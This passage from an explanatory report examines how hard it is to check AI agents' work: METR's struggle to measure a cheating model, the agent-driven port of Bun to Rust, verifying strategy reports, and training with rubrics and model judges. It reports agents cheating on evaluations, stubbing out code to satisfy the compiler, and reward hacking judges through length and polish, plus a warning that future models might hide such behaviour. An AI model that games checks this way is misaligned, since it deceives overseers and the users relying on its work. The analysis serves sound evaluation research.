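None of these rules is satisfactory. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under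 METR's usual rule. The highest figure would put it far ahead of both. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

Test results alone don't show this kind of cheating, so someone has to examine how the agent passed. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour fairly easy to spot, but warns that a future model that shows much less of it could have learned to avoid detection.

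### The port of Bun

Imperfect tests can still support very large projects done by agents. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, and until 2026 it consisted mainly of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running up to about 64 copies at once. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

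The existing test suite made the method possible. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the old and new versions. Willison (2026) calls this "a crucial enabling factor", because the suite could serve as a standard that any version of Bun had to meet. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks.

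Sumner's system also used the suite to assign work to the agents, giving them a queue of failing tests to fix, each with its error message. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once all tests passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that they were really running, since an agent could also have got rid of failures by skipping tests.

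Earlier in the project, before the code was complete enough to test, the compiler served as the check, and the agents gamed it. When told to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process, so the agents had much less autonomy than the scale of the job might suggest.

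The port introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults in things that had worked before. In one, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the old code used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects reached that limit, but the tests didn't catch the fault because none of them used that many. Another fault appeared only in the version that users receive, because Rust omits certain debugging statements from that version and one of them contained a necessary step. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19.

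Most of these details come only from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the company that bought Bun in 2025. He also reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the port since June. In July, Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his installed copy of Claude Code.

A port is unusually easy to check, even compared with other software work. The old program already defined the right behaviour, so agents could compare each new file with the one it replaced. People had also built up the tests over several years. An agent adding a new feature has no old version to copy and often no tests to pass.

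### Changes that only live use can test

Some software work has no useful test before release. Beckett (2026) argues in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* that this is true of keeping large systems running. His main example is moving data between the machines of a database while customers keep writing to it. The same commands can be safe on a normal day and disastrous during a partial outage, so inspecting them is not enough to tell whether they are right. A realistic simulation would have to reproduce the system's traffic and its many partial failures, which would be enormously expensive.

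A 2017 outage of Amazon's S3 storage service shows the difficulty of checking commands automatically. An operator running a standard command mistyped one input and removed far more servers than intended. A simple limit on the input might have caught the mistake. But nothing in the command showed that the servers also supported two other parts of the service, including the index of everything stored in the region. Both parts needed a full restart, which took hours.

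Engineers partly make up for the missing test with canary releases. They send a small share of live traffic to the changed system, compare the results statistically with the old system's, and extend the change only if nothing looks wrong. This provides a check, but each trial takes time and exposes real users to possible faults, so an agent cannot practise on it thousands of times. Beckett offers no measurements of how agents perform at such work. He also points out that parts of it, such as forecasting capacity and checking configuration files, are easy to verify. Tasks within software engineering therefore also differ in how easy they are to check.

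Much of software has the advantage of partial checks that take little effort to run and can be repeated after every change. No single check establishes that a program is correct, and the errors that the checks miss limit how much an agent can gain by trying again, as the calculations for repeated attempts showed. But when a fault gets past the tests, a programmer can add a test that reproduces it, and every later version then has to pass that test too. Since the merge, Bun's team has also continuously run a program that feeds machine-generated input to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July, it had run those parts 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

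## Why a research or strategy report is hard to check

A company that acts on a bad strategy report may never find out that anything was wrong, unlike a programmer whose code crashes. Suppose a firm that sells coffee machines to offices in its home country asks a research agent whether to enter a foreign market. The agent searches the web, writes a report of 300 claims and recommends entering.

### What the report contains

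In this invented example, 160 of the claims are facts quoted from sources, 60 are figures the agent computed, and 50 are syntheses, which each draw one conclusion from several sources. The rest are 29 forecasts and the recommendation itself. The agent has also left things out, and nobody can count these omissions.

| Content | Example | What would count as a check | Who could do it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
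| 160 quoted facts | Offices there bought 40,000 machines last year | Finding the figure in the cited source, then finding out whether the source is right | Any careful reader, then someone who knows how the source collected its data | On delivery |
| 60 computed figures | Sales grew by 8% a year | Repeating the calculation on the same data | A program or an analyst | On delivery |
| 50 syntheses | Buyers care more about fast repairs than about price | Reading all the sources, including any that point the other way | Someone who knows the industry | After days of work |
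| 29 forecasts | The firm will have 5% of the market in three years | Comparing the forecast with the result | The firm's accountants | Three years later |
| 1 recommendation | Enter through a local distributor | Comparing the result with what staying out would have brought | Nobody, strictly speaking | Never in full |
| Omissions | A rival is building a factory there | Searching again from scratch | Someone who knows the market and does not rely on the report | On delivery, or once the omission has caused a loss |

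Only computed figures, such as growth rates, can be checked almost as easily as software. A program can repeat the calculation in a second, but that doesn't show whether growth was the right thing to calculate. A quoted fact needs two separate checks, one that the cited source supports the report's claim and another that the source is correct.

The claims also depend on one another. The recommendation depends on the forecast of a 5% market share, which depends on the view that buyers care most about fast repairs. If that view is wrong, the recommendation may be wrong. A hundred other claims, such as the population of the capital, could be wrong without changing the recommendation. The percentage of correct claims is therefore a poor guide to whether the client should follow it.

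### Errors in combining sources

Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, is a rare case of a research agent whose accuracy has been measured by type of claim. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. On an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three of the agent's reports. The scientists did not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to reproduce the result with their own analysis or look for support in the literature.

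They confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of the syntheses (11 of 19). With so few syntheses, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Several of the authors, including Mitchener, also work for Edison. If the same rates held for the market-entry report, about 21 of its 50 syntheses would be wrong, compared with about 29 of its 160 quoted facts. Nobody has shown that the rates carry over from science to market research.

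In one run, Kosmos drew a conclusion that went further than its data allowed, even though its figures were right. It analysed chemicals in the brains of mice that researchers had put into a cold, torpor-like state, and its estimates for the 15 chemicals that mattered most were almost identical to those of the human researchers. Kosmos concluded that brain cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the human researchers had also suggested, but it also ruled out that the cells were making new ones. The data covered only the amounts present at one moment, and ruling out new production requires measuring how fast the amounts change. A person who repeated the arithmetic would not have found this error. Similarly, one year's sales figures for coffee machines could be accurate and still not show whether customers stay with their supplier.

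Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos does badly at interpretation because it mistakes statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones. Their evaluation did not cover whether Kosmos chose the most useful analyses. They know of no automated method that reliably judges whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so experts have to spend a lot of time finding the valuable results in each report.

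*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares how agents fail when searching for a single answer and when writing a report. In the search tasks, a run succeeded if its answer matched a reference answer. Typical failures were poor search queries, the most common problem for both models on BrowseComp, and stopping too early. Report writing had no uniform standard of success, so the researchers used one benchmark's scores for qualities such as coverage, depth and accurate citation.

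OpenAI's GPT-5 checked the reports for three kinds of error: drifting from the client's question, inventing content to fill gaps, and ignoring contradictions between sources or relying too heavily on one of them. Open Deep Research, a system running on GPT-5, drifted from the question in 51 of 100 tasks and invented content in 25. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in only 7 tasks but invented content in 80. These counts are rough because GPT-5 made the judgements, including those about the system that runs on it. The two systems also differ in both software and model, so it is impossible to tell which caused the difference in errors.

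Contradictions are especially easy to miss when a reader checks one claim at a time. One of the tasks asked whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can measurably benefit its region. The agent presented conflicting figures and did not reconcile them. Two conflicting figures can both have genuine sources and pass a citation check. To find every contradiction in a report of 300 claims, a reader would in principle have to compare 44,850 pairs. Most pairs concern unrelated matters, but someone still has to identify the related ones.

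### Six obstacles and their remedies

People often call all such work "hard to verify", which hides the fact that the obstacles differ and need different remedies.

Sometimes a check is possible but too expensive. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find one number in a particular table in each of a million PDF files. To check an answer, a person has to repeat the task by opening the file, finding the table and reading the number. Cheaper labour and sampling both help. If the coffee-machine firm checks 30 of the 160 quoted facts at random and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than a tenth of them are wrong.

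Having a second model do the checking can help even when checking is about as hard as the task itself, although the same essay calls this circular. If two models read the table separately and get the same number, that number is more likely to be right, unless the models tend to share mistakes, as Iyengar's model judges often did.

Other checks are easy but come too late. The firm's accountants can compare a forecast market share with the real one, but only after three years, and more reviewers would not shorten the wait. The firm can ask the agent for forecasts that come due sooner, such as how many dealers will sign up within three months, but these are only loosely related to the result the firm cares about. Developers can also ask an agent to write a report using only sources from before 2022, then compare its forecasts with what happened. But the model may have learned the outcome in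 training, just as coding models had memorised the fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

Even after three years, the firm sees the result of only the choice it made. If it stayed out of the market, it never learns what it would have earned there. Its accounts show the losses from bad advice to enter but not the profits missed through bad advice to stay out, so an overcautious adviser can appear to have made no mistakes. An agent trained on such a record could learn to advise against everything. To correct for this, the firm could try selling in one city first or look at similar firms that made the opposite choice, though no other firm or city will match its own case exactly.

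Chance is a separate obstacle, because the outcome of a decision depends partly on luck. Suppose that a good adviser's recommendations work out 70% of the time and a poor adviser's 50%. If the client starts out thinking that either kind is equally likely, one success raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to only 58%. The client would need the results of about 60 decisions to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way. A software company may collect that many results in a minute, but few firms enter 60 foreign markets. A company that sells the same agent to thousands of clients could pool their results if they agreed to share them. A single client needs an expert to judge the advice by what the agent could have known at the time.

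None of these remedies helps if people disagree about what a good report is. A sales director may want the fastest way to grow, while a finance director wants to limit the possible loss. They can read the same accurate report and reach opposite verdicts, and more data will not settle the disagreement. Someone with authority has to choose the standard, preferably before the agent starts work. The firm could decide, for example, that it will risk at most $2 million and must recover its investment within five years. That makes part of the report checkable, although experts may still disagree about how well the agent argued its case.

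Omissions are hard to check because they leave no trace in the text. A client who confirms all 300 claims will still not learn about the rival's factory. Somebody has to search for what is missing, and a checklist of tariffs, licences, competitors and so on can guide the search. Wei points out that such preparation can make checking easier without making it trivial. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps someone mark the answers, but a correct answer may not be on it. Similarly, a general checklist will miss whatever is peculiar to one market.

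The firm could also commission several reports and compare them. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs of Kosmos may not make the same discoveries and that small changes in how a scientist words the goal can alter its direction. This variability is a weakness in a single report, but it means a second run may find what the first one missed. Comparing reports will not help if the news about the factory has appeared only in a local trade paper that none of the agents can read.

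The recommendation faces most of these obstacles at once. Its result comes late, depends partly on luck, cannot be compared with anything and may please one director but not the other. Removing one obstacle does not make the recommendation checkable, whereas spending a little more money might be enough to check the quoted facts.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Buyers of expert advice had this problem long before AI. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as clothes, from goods they can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase. Its typical example was a repair. A car owner notices that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

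*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways the buyer of a credence good can lose. The expert may do too little, do more than the customer needs, or charge for work never done. A research agent can do all three. It may skim a few web pages when the question needs a week of study, deliver 300 claims when one licensing rule would have answered it, or list sources it never opened.

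Customers of experts seem to get more treatment than they need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' better health may explain some of the difference, but surgeons being less ready to operate on patients who can judge their advice would also produce it.

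Buyers often can't judge a service by its outcome. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a car brakes just as well if the mechanic replaced the brake shoes too early. A tooth may also start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Similarly, good sales in the new market would not show that the coffee-machine firm needed the report, and poor sales would not show that the report was bad.

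People have found partial solutions. Some car owners ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot, which proves that he replaced it. Similarly, a log of the agent's searches shows the client which pages the agent opened, though not whether it understood them or should have opened others. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that doctors do not profit from the drugs they prescribe. A firm could likewise avoid taking advice on market entry from a consultancy that hopes to manage the entry. A warranty makes the expert pay for failure, but it works best when both sides can tell whether the expert failed, and with a strategy report the expert can always blame bad luck.

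The comparison between agents and mechanics is limited because an agent can be wrong without hiding anything. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe the seller's superior information as the feature that sets such markets apart, and the usual worry is that the expert knows what the customer needs and hides it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave aside the possibility that some experts are worse than others at diagnosis, but with an agent that may be the main concern. Warranties and separate roles give a seller a reason to be honest, but they do not make unintentional mistakes easier to find.

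### Is checking easier than doing?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much this matters. Paul Christiano has argued that checking work is generally easier than producing it, which would let people delegate a great deal to AI, including AI safety research. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) takes the opposite view. Wentworth presents his account of Christiano's position as a best guess, and one reader replied that it was not accurate at all.

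John Wentworth believes that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. For example, when a chair and screen are badly placed, people bend their necks without thinking about it, and the pain comes only hours later. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. He expects delegated AI work to have the same problem. The coffee-machine firm might check every source for the sales figures without thinking to ask whether the figures include second-hand machines.

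One reader who shares Christiano's view replied that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. Checking can be hard, as long as it is easier than doing the work. A refrigerator may well have hidden flaws, but that is a reason not to buy one only if the buyer could build a better refrigerator with less effort than it takes to find the flaws. Similarly, the firm's own staff might also have missed the rival's factory, so the fair comparison is between the agent's report after checking and the report the staff would have written.

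Wentworth answered that a single property can make delegation fail if it is both essential and hard to check. He was thinking of AI systems that could kill everyone, but the point also applies to smaller losses. Suppose using the agent saves the firm $8,000 in staff time, even after checking, and an unnoticed serious flaw would cost it $2 million. The agent is worth using only if its checked report is at most 0.4 percentage points more likely to contain such a flaw than a report by the firm's staff. If the possible loss were $20,000, the firm could accept a difference of 40 points. The reply to Wentworth is therefore strong when mistakes cost little, but much weaker when one hidden mistake can be ruinous.

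Wentworth also points out that some things are easy to make but impossible to check in general. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. The usual answer is that a client who can't tell whether a delivered program will stop can reject it and ask for a simpler one. A firm could likewise refuse any synthesis from its agent that rests on more than three sources, for example. This makes checking easier, but the firm may lose the most valuable conclusions.

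Defenders of delegation also note that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm. Someone who finds a security hole in a program, for example, can prove it by breaking in. So a second agent could search for flaws and leave people to confirm what it finds. Wentworth doubts that people can always confirm a flaw, even once it has been pointed out. He considers juries, for example, very unreliable, even though each side's lawyer points out the flaws in the other's case. Both views could be right about different parts of the market-entry report. If a second agent reports that a rival is building a factory, the firm can confirm it with a phone call. But if the agent objects that a 5% market share is too optimistic, the firm has two opinions and no quick way to choose between them.

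## Rubrics and model judges as substitute checks

To train a research agent or compare it with a rival, developers need a way to grade whole reports without an answer key. Experts are too slow and expensive to grade the thousands of drafts that training produces, so most developers rely on a model judge.

### Ways to mark a whole report

The simplest method is to give the judge the client's question and the report, and ask for a single score, perhaps out of ten. This takes little computing, but the score doesn't identify what was wrong with the report, and a small difference between two scores may not reflect a difference in quality.

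The judge can instead read two reports on the same question and choose the better one. Training needs a number for each report, which can be the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, a report that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas scoring each report separately takes eight. A win shows only that a report is better than its rivals, so the best of eight bad reports still gets the highest reward.

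A rubric splits the judgement into explicit criteria, usually with a weight for each. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which rate several qualities separately, from atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. If *v* is the score on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and *w* is its weight, the reward for a report with *K* criteria is

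*R* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ).

With yes-or-no criteria, this is the weighted share of criteria that the report meets.

### A perfect score for the worse report

Suppose the coffee-machine firm grades two versions of its market-entry report against five criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates yearly demand | 3 | Met | Met |
| Names the main competitors | 2 | Met | Met |
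| Covers tariffs and licences | 2 | Met | Met |
| Compares at least two ways of entering | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Lists the main risks | 1 | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Version A puts demand at 40,000 machines a year and recommends entering. But 15,000 of those machines were second-hand, so the market for new ones is only 25,000. With a 5% share, the firm would sell 1,250 machines a year instead of 2,000. If it needs to sell 1,600 to cover its costs, it should stay out. Version B uses the right figure and advises against entering. It loses two points for not comparing ways to enter, though that comparison would be of little use given its advice.

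If these were the only two drafts in a training group, Version A would get an advantage of +1 and Version B −1. Training would then make reports like Version A more likely. Both versions meet the first criterion because any estimate of demand meets it.

A sixth criterion with a weight of 3, requiring the estimate to leave out second-hand machines, would reverse the result. Version A would score 10/13, or 0.77, and Version B 11/13, or 0.85. But the rubric writer would already have to know about the second-hand trade. A more general criterion, such as "the demand estimate is correct", helps only if the judge can find the correct figure.

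### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues' method, Rubrics as Rewards, replaces the verifier's score in the training loop with a rubric score. As Motwani and colleagues describe it, a judge model scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. The judge is often larger and stronger than the model being trained. Later methods mostly differ in where the criteria come from and whether they change during training.

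Rubric criteria can come from people's choices between reports. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three voting on each pair. The researchers trained a model to write a separate rubric for each question. They rewarded it when its rubric gave the higher score to the report that most of the voting experts preferred.

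On pairs held back from training, the learned rubrics matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote when simply asked. A single human-written rubric for all questions matched it 48.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The pairs were hard to separate because the researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question. A general criterion such as "thorough analysis" would also fail to separate Version A from Version B in a market with many second-hand machines.

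A model can also do research before it writes the rubric. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model searches for facts, requirements and common mistakes related to a question, then turns them into yes-or-no criteria that require particular content or rule out a particular false claim. If the search found the second-hand trade, this method could produce the criterion that the firm's rubric lacked.

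The resulting system, DR-Rubric, needed only 1,000 training examples, while rival systems used between 16,000 and 90,000. In another version, the model in training wrote its own rubrics over three rounds. Mei and colleagues count this as 3,000 examples, although each round used the same 1,000 tasks. The first round improved the model's reasoning but weakened its research skills, which later rounds partly restored.

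A criterion also stops affecting which drafts training reinforces once every draft in a group gets full marks on it. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training and leaves the others unchanged. A model compares the current drafts, looks for differences in quality that the rubric misses, and writes new criteria about them. The experiments used video scripts, which are open-ended like reports but contain far fewer facts to check.

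Rubric Curriculum RL, the method of Motwani and colleagues, starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 training steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so the method needs no stronger model. It compares drafts in pairs, one criterion at a time.

| Method | Starting model | Compared with | Result | Grader |
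|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards, as run by Motwani and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The untrained model, on fiction | Won 57.5% of comparisons | GPT-5.2 |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Qwen3-4B | The untrained model, on fiction | Won 73.9% of comparisons | GPT-5.2 |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | Qwen3-4B | The untrained model, on fiction | Won 70.5% of comparisons | People |
| Rubrics learned from preferences (Lv and colleagues) | Tongyi-DeepResearch | The same agent trained on GPT-5's rubrics | 49.3 against 43.4 on DeepResearch Bench | Model judges |
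| DR-Rubric with GPT-5's research (Mei and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | The best rival system of similar size | 43.0 against 39.8 on DeepResearch Bench | A model judge, as is usual on this benchmark |
| RARE (Tian and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | The same model trained on a fixed rubric for each task | 75.8 against 72.0 on video scripts | GPT-5.4 |

The results support the claim that rubrics can improve open-ended writing, but most of these results come from model judges. The learned rubrics were only five percentage points better than GPT-5's at predicting the experts' choices, yet the agent trained with them scored much higher. Small improvements in the reward may add up over a long training run. The agent may also have learned to produce what the benchmark's judges score highly. Only people comparing the finished reports could settle which explanation is right.

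DR-Rubric's lead depends on the test conditions. Mei and colleagues ran all systems on a simulated search engine, where no rival, including DR Tulu, scored above 39.8 on DeepResearch Bench. Lv and colleagues cite a published DR Tulu score of 43.4 on the same benchmark. That is slightly above DR-Rubric's score, though the two figures come from different set-ups.

In the RARE experiments, GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria used in training and graded the final scripts, so the trained model may have learned GPT-5.4's particular preferences. However, Tian and colleagues report that people who compared scripts without knowing their origin also favoured the method.

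Rubric Curriculum RL has the most direct human evidence, but people compared its stories with those of the untrained model, not those from Rubrics as Rewards. On a second writing benchmark, the two training methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3, while the untrained model scored 77.0. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, Rubric Curriculum RL did better than competing methods, including one that used a separate rubric for each question.

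### How often judges agree with people

Researchers can test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using documents that averaged about 9,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, covers research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning. They tested seven models with and without rubrics and reference answers, and ran one of the models in two modes.

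Accuracy averaged 56.4% across all 32 combinations, while guessing between two documents would give 50%. Only 12 combinations exceeded 60%. The best, Qwen3-Max with reference answers, reached 67.4%. These figures somewhat understate the judges' ability to compare texts, because the researchers also counted refusals and prompts that were too long for the judge as errors. General ability did not guarantee good judging, since GPT-5.2 did worse than several open models.

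Rubrics helped most on plain-text research reports from DeepResearch Bench, where they raised judges' average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. On a new set of 640 reports that included tables and figures, accuracy rose only from 41.8% to 47.9%. Rubrics made judges less accurate on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. Reference answers, which a strategy report does not have, had their largest effect on a task where the judge only had to decide whether a final answer matched the reference, raising accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%.

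In a newer test, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much higher figure using GPT-5.5 as judge. Combining rubric marks for each report with pairwise comparisons matched a human reviewer's preference in 69 of 80 pairs of research reports, or 86%. GPT-5.5 matched 67 when it was simply given both reports and asked to choose, so the combined method may have added nothing.

The gap between the LongJudgeBench and CompareDR results has several possible causes. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.2, the latest OpenAI model in LongJudgeBench, and some CompareDR pairs differed greatly in quality, which made them easier to judge. All the human preferences in CompareDR also came from one reviewer on the project team. The method identified none of the seven pairs that the reviewer called a tie, and it agreed with the reviewer only 59% of the time on which report had better evidence.

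Wu and colleagues also tested whether a judge can detect when a report gets better or worse. They produced 120 edited reports, and people confirmed that 40 were better than the original, 40 worse and 40 equally good. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge, the combined method correctly identified 32 of the 40 better reports but only 19 of the 40 worse ones. When the judge scored each report separately on the same criteria, it identified 6 of the better reports and 14 of the worse ones. Direct comparison therefore seems to help a great deal. However, the combined method may do worse on other reports, because the researchers used these same ones to choose the cut-off for a tie.

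Agreement with human raters is also a limited test of a model judge when the raters do not check facts. The annotators of the 640 reports in LongJudgeBench rated structure, presentation and bias, and Chen and colleagues did not ask them to check facts thoroughly. A judge could match such annotators perfectly and still prefer Version A of the market-entry report, because the error about second-hand machines does not affect its structure or style.

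### When the experts disagree

Experts often disagree about which report is better, which makes it hard to know how good a model judge can get. Chen and colleagues cite 68.44% agreement among the three experts who scored each report for DeepResearch Bench. In the study by Lv and colleagues, two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. They agreed more often on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

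Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any judge, which would put their rubrics, at 65.7%, close to the best possible result. But they tested the rubrics against the majority vote of three experts, which can be more reliable than a single expert's judgment, so the true limit depends on why experts disagree.

- Suppose all experts agree on 43% of pairs and the rest are so close that each expert in effect tosses a coin. Two experts then agree on 71% of pairs (43% plus half of 57%), and no judge can expect to match the majority more often than that.
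- Suppose instead that one report is really better in every pair and each expert independently recognises it 82.7% of the time. Two experts again agree on 71% of pairs (0.827² + 0.173²), but the majority of three is right 92% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match the majority on 92% of pairs.

Under both assumptions, all three experts would also agree on about 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% in the data. The votes therefore cannot show whether the learned rubrics are near their limit or far below it. Asking 20 experts about each pair would help, because votes would split about evenly on pairs too close to call and about 17 to 3 on the others.

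LongJudgeBench provides some evidence that agreement between individual experts is not a firm limit on how closely a model judge can match experts. On DeepResearch Bench, GPT-4o-mini with a rubric and a reference report ranked 74.7% of pairs in the same order as the experts' average scores, while agreement among the experts was 68.44%. The comparison is rough because the two percentages may not measure agreement in the same way.

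Nobody can estimate the limit for CompareDR because only one person judged each pair. Most readers may have sided with the judge in some of its 11 disagreements with that reviewer, or with the reviewer in all 11.

### Over-optimisation

A judge that is accurate enough to compare finished reports can still be a poor guide for training, because it is open to reward hacking. This leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. Motwani and colleagues observed this when they trained a model to write fiction with a fixed rubric. The judge's scores rose steadily almost to the maximum, but in a separate evaluation the model's win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve.

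Length and polish are among the features a model can exploit. One report in LongJudgeBench answered a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation was uncertain. It ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the simulation software at length, but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Another report, 14,000 tokens long, described the wrong technology because the two had similar names. Qwen3-Max gave it 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

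The edited reports in CompareDR point to a similar problem. When people had confirmed that a report's readability had changed, the judge got the direction right in 21 of 25 cases. It was right in only 8 of 18 cases for changes in evidence, and in 8 of 22 for changes in how the report combined its findings. The samples are small, but an agent trained with such a judge would get a much clearer reward for better presentation than for better evidence. This difference alone could make reports more polished without making them more reliable.

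Some biases in model judges do less harm in training because the agent cannot exploit them. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of paired creative texts, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in 79% of cases and Kimi-K2.6 in 11%. This order bias makes the reward less accurate, but an agent doesn't control whether the judge reads its draft first. Developers can also show each pair in both orders and average the results. A preference for long reports does more harm because an agent can learn to exploit it by writing longer drafts.

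A rubric also encourages drafts that meet its criteria in form only. An agent could satisfy the firm's fourth criterion by adding a paragraph on a joint venture it never seriously considered. It could meet the fifth by listing risks that apply to every market, such as exchange rates and new competitors. Stricter wording helps up to a point. The firm could require a cost estimate for each way of entering the market, but the agent could then give a number with no basis.

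Judges may also favour models from their own family, whose style and mistakes resemble theirs. In training, the judge often comes from the same family as the model it grades. Rubric Curriculum RL uses a copy of the starting model as the judge, and Tian and colleagues had Qwen3.7-Plus score a smaller Qwen model's drafts. Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from checking their own answers, which suggests that a judge may overlook errors it would make itself.

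CompareDR allows a small test of this favouritism. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each graded reports from the research agents of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meituan, a Chinese company where several of CompareDR's researchers work. DeepSeek's model ranked the four agents in the same order as GPT-5.5. Gemini moved Meituan's agent above OpenAI's and Anthropic's but did not move Google's up. The rankings show no clear favouritism, though a comparison of four agents could easily miss a moderate bias.

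### Remedies for over-optimisation

The main remedy in recent experiments is to change the criteria before the model can exploit them for long. With Rubric Curriculum RL, the model's win rate against its untrained version kept rising and reached about 75% after 1,300 training steps, whereas with Rubrics as Rewards it levelled off between 55% and 65%. Rubric Curriculum RL also kept the stories more varied, but it combines changing criteria with pairwise comparison, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

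Changing the criteria during training can also make results worse. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that do this, and both scored slightly lower than fixed rubrics, averaging 71.6 and 70.4 compared with 72.8 and 72.0. They suggest that the revisions can remove criteria that still separate good drafts from bad ones. RARE replaces only criteria that every draft already meets in full, and it beat the fixed rubrics. It scored highest (75.8) when the new criteria described a flaw in the current drafts, and lower (74.0) when they described a desirable quality.

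Developers can also test a rubric against experts before they train on it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their verdicts. The researchers turned this feedback into four weighted criteria and, before training, checked that a judge using them ranked queries as the experts did.

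The reward then combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer. This improved a standard measure of search quality by up to 6% compared with training on simpler pass-or-fail rewards. The automatic measure limits how far the model can drift towards merely satisfying the rubric, because a query that reads well but finds nothing gets a low score. A strategy report allows fewer automatic checks, though a program could at least recompute its growth rates.

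None of these remedies is likely to catch an error that all the drafts share, because RARE writes new criteria by comparing the current drafts, and pairwise judging rewards the better drafts. If all eight drafts of the market-entry report take their figure of 40,000 machines from the same trade association, comparing them reveals no difference in the demand estimate. Training can then improve the rest of the report, but the firm will still enter a market that is too small unless somebody finds out what the association counted.

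## Checking a long report claim by claim

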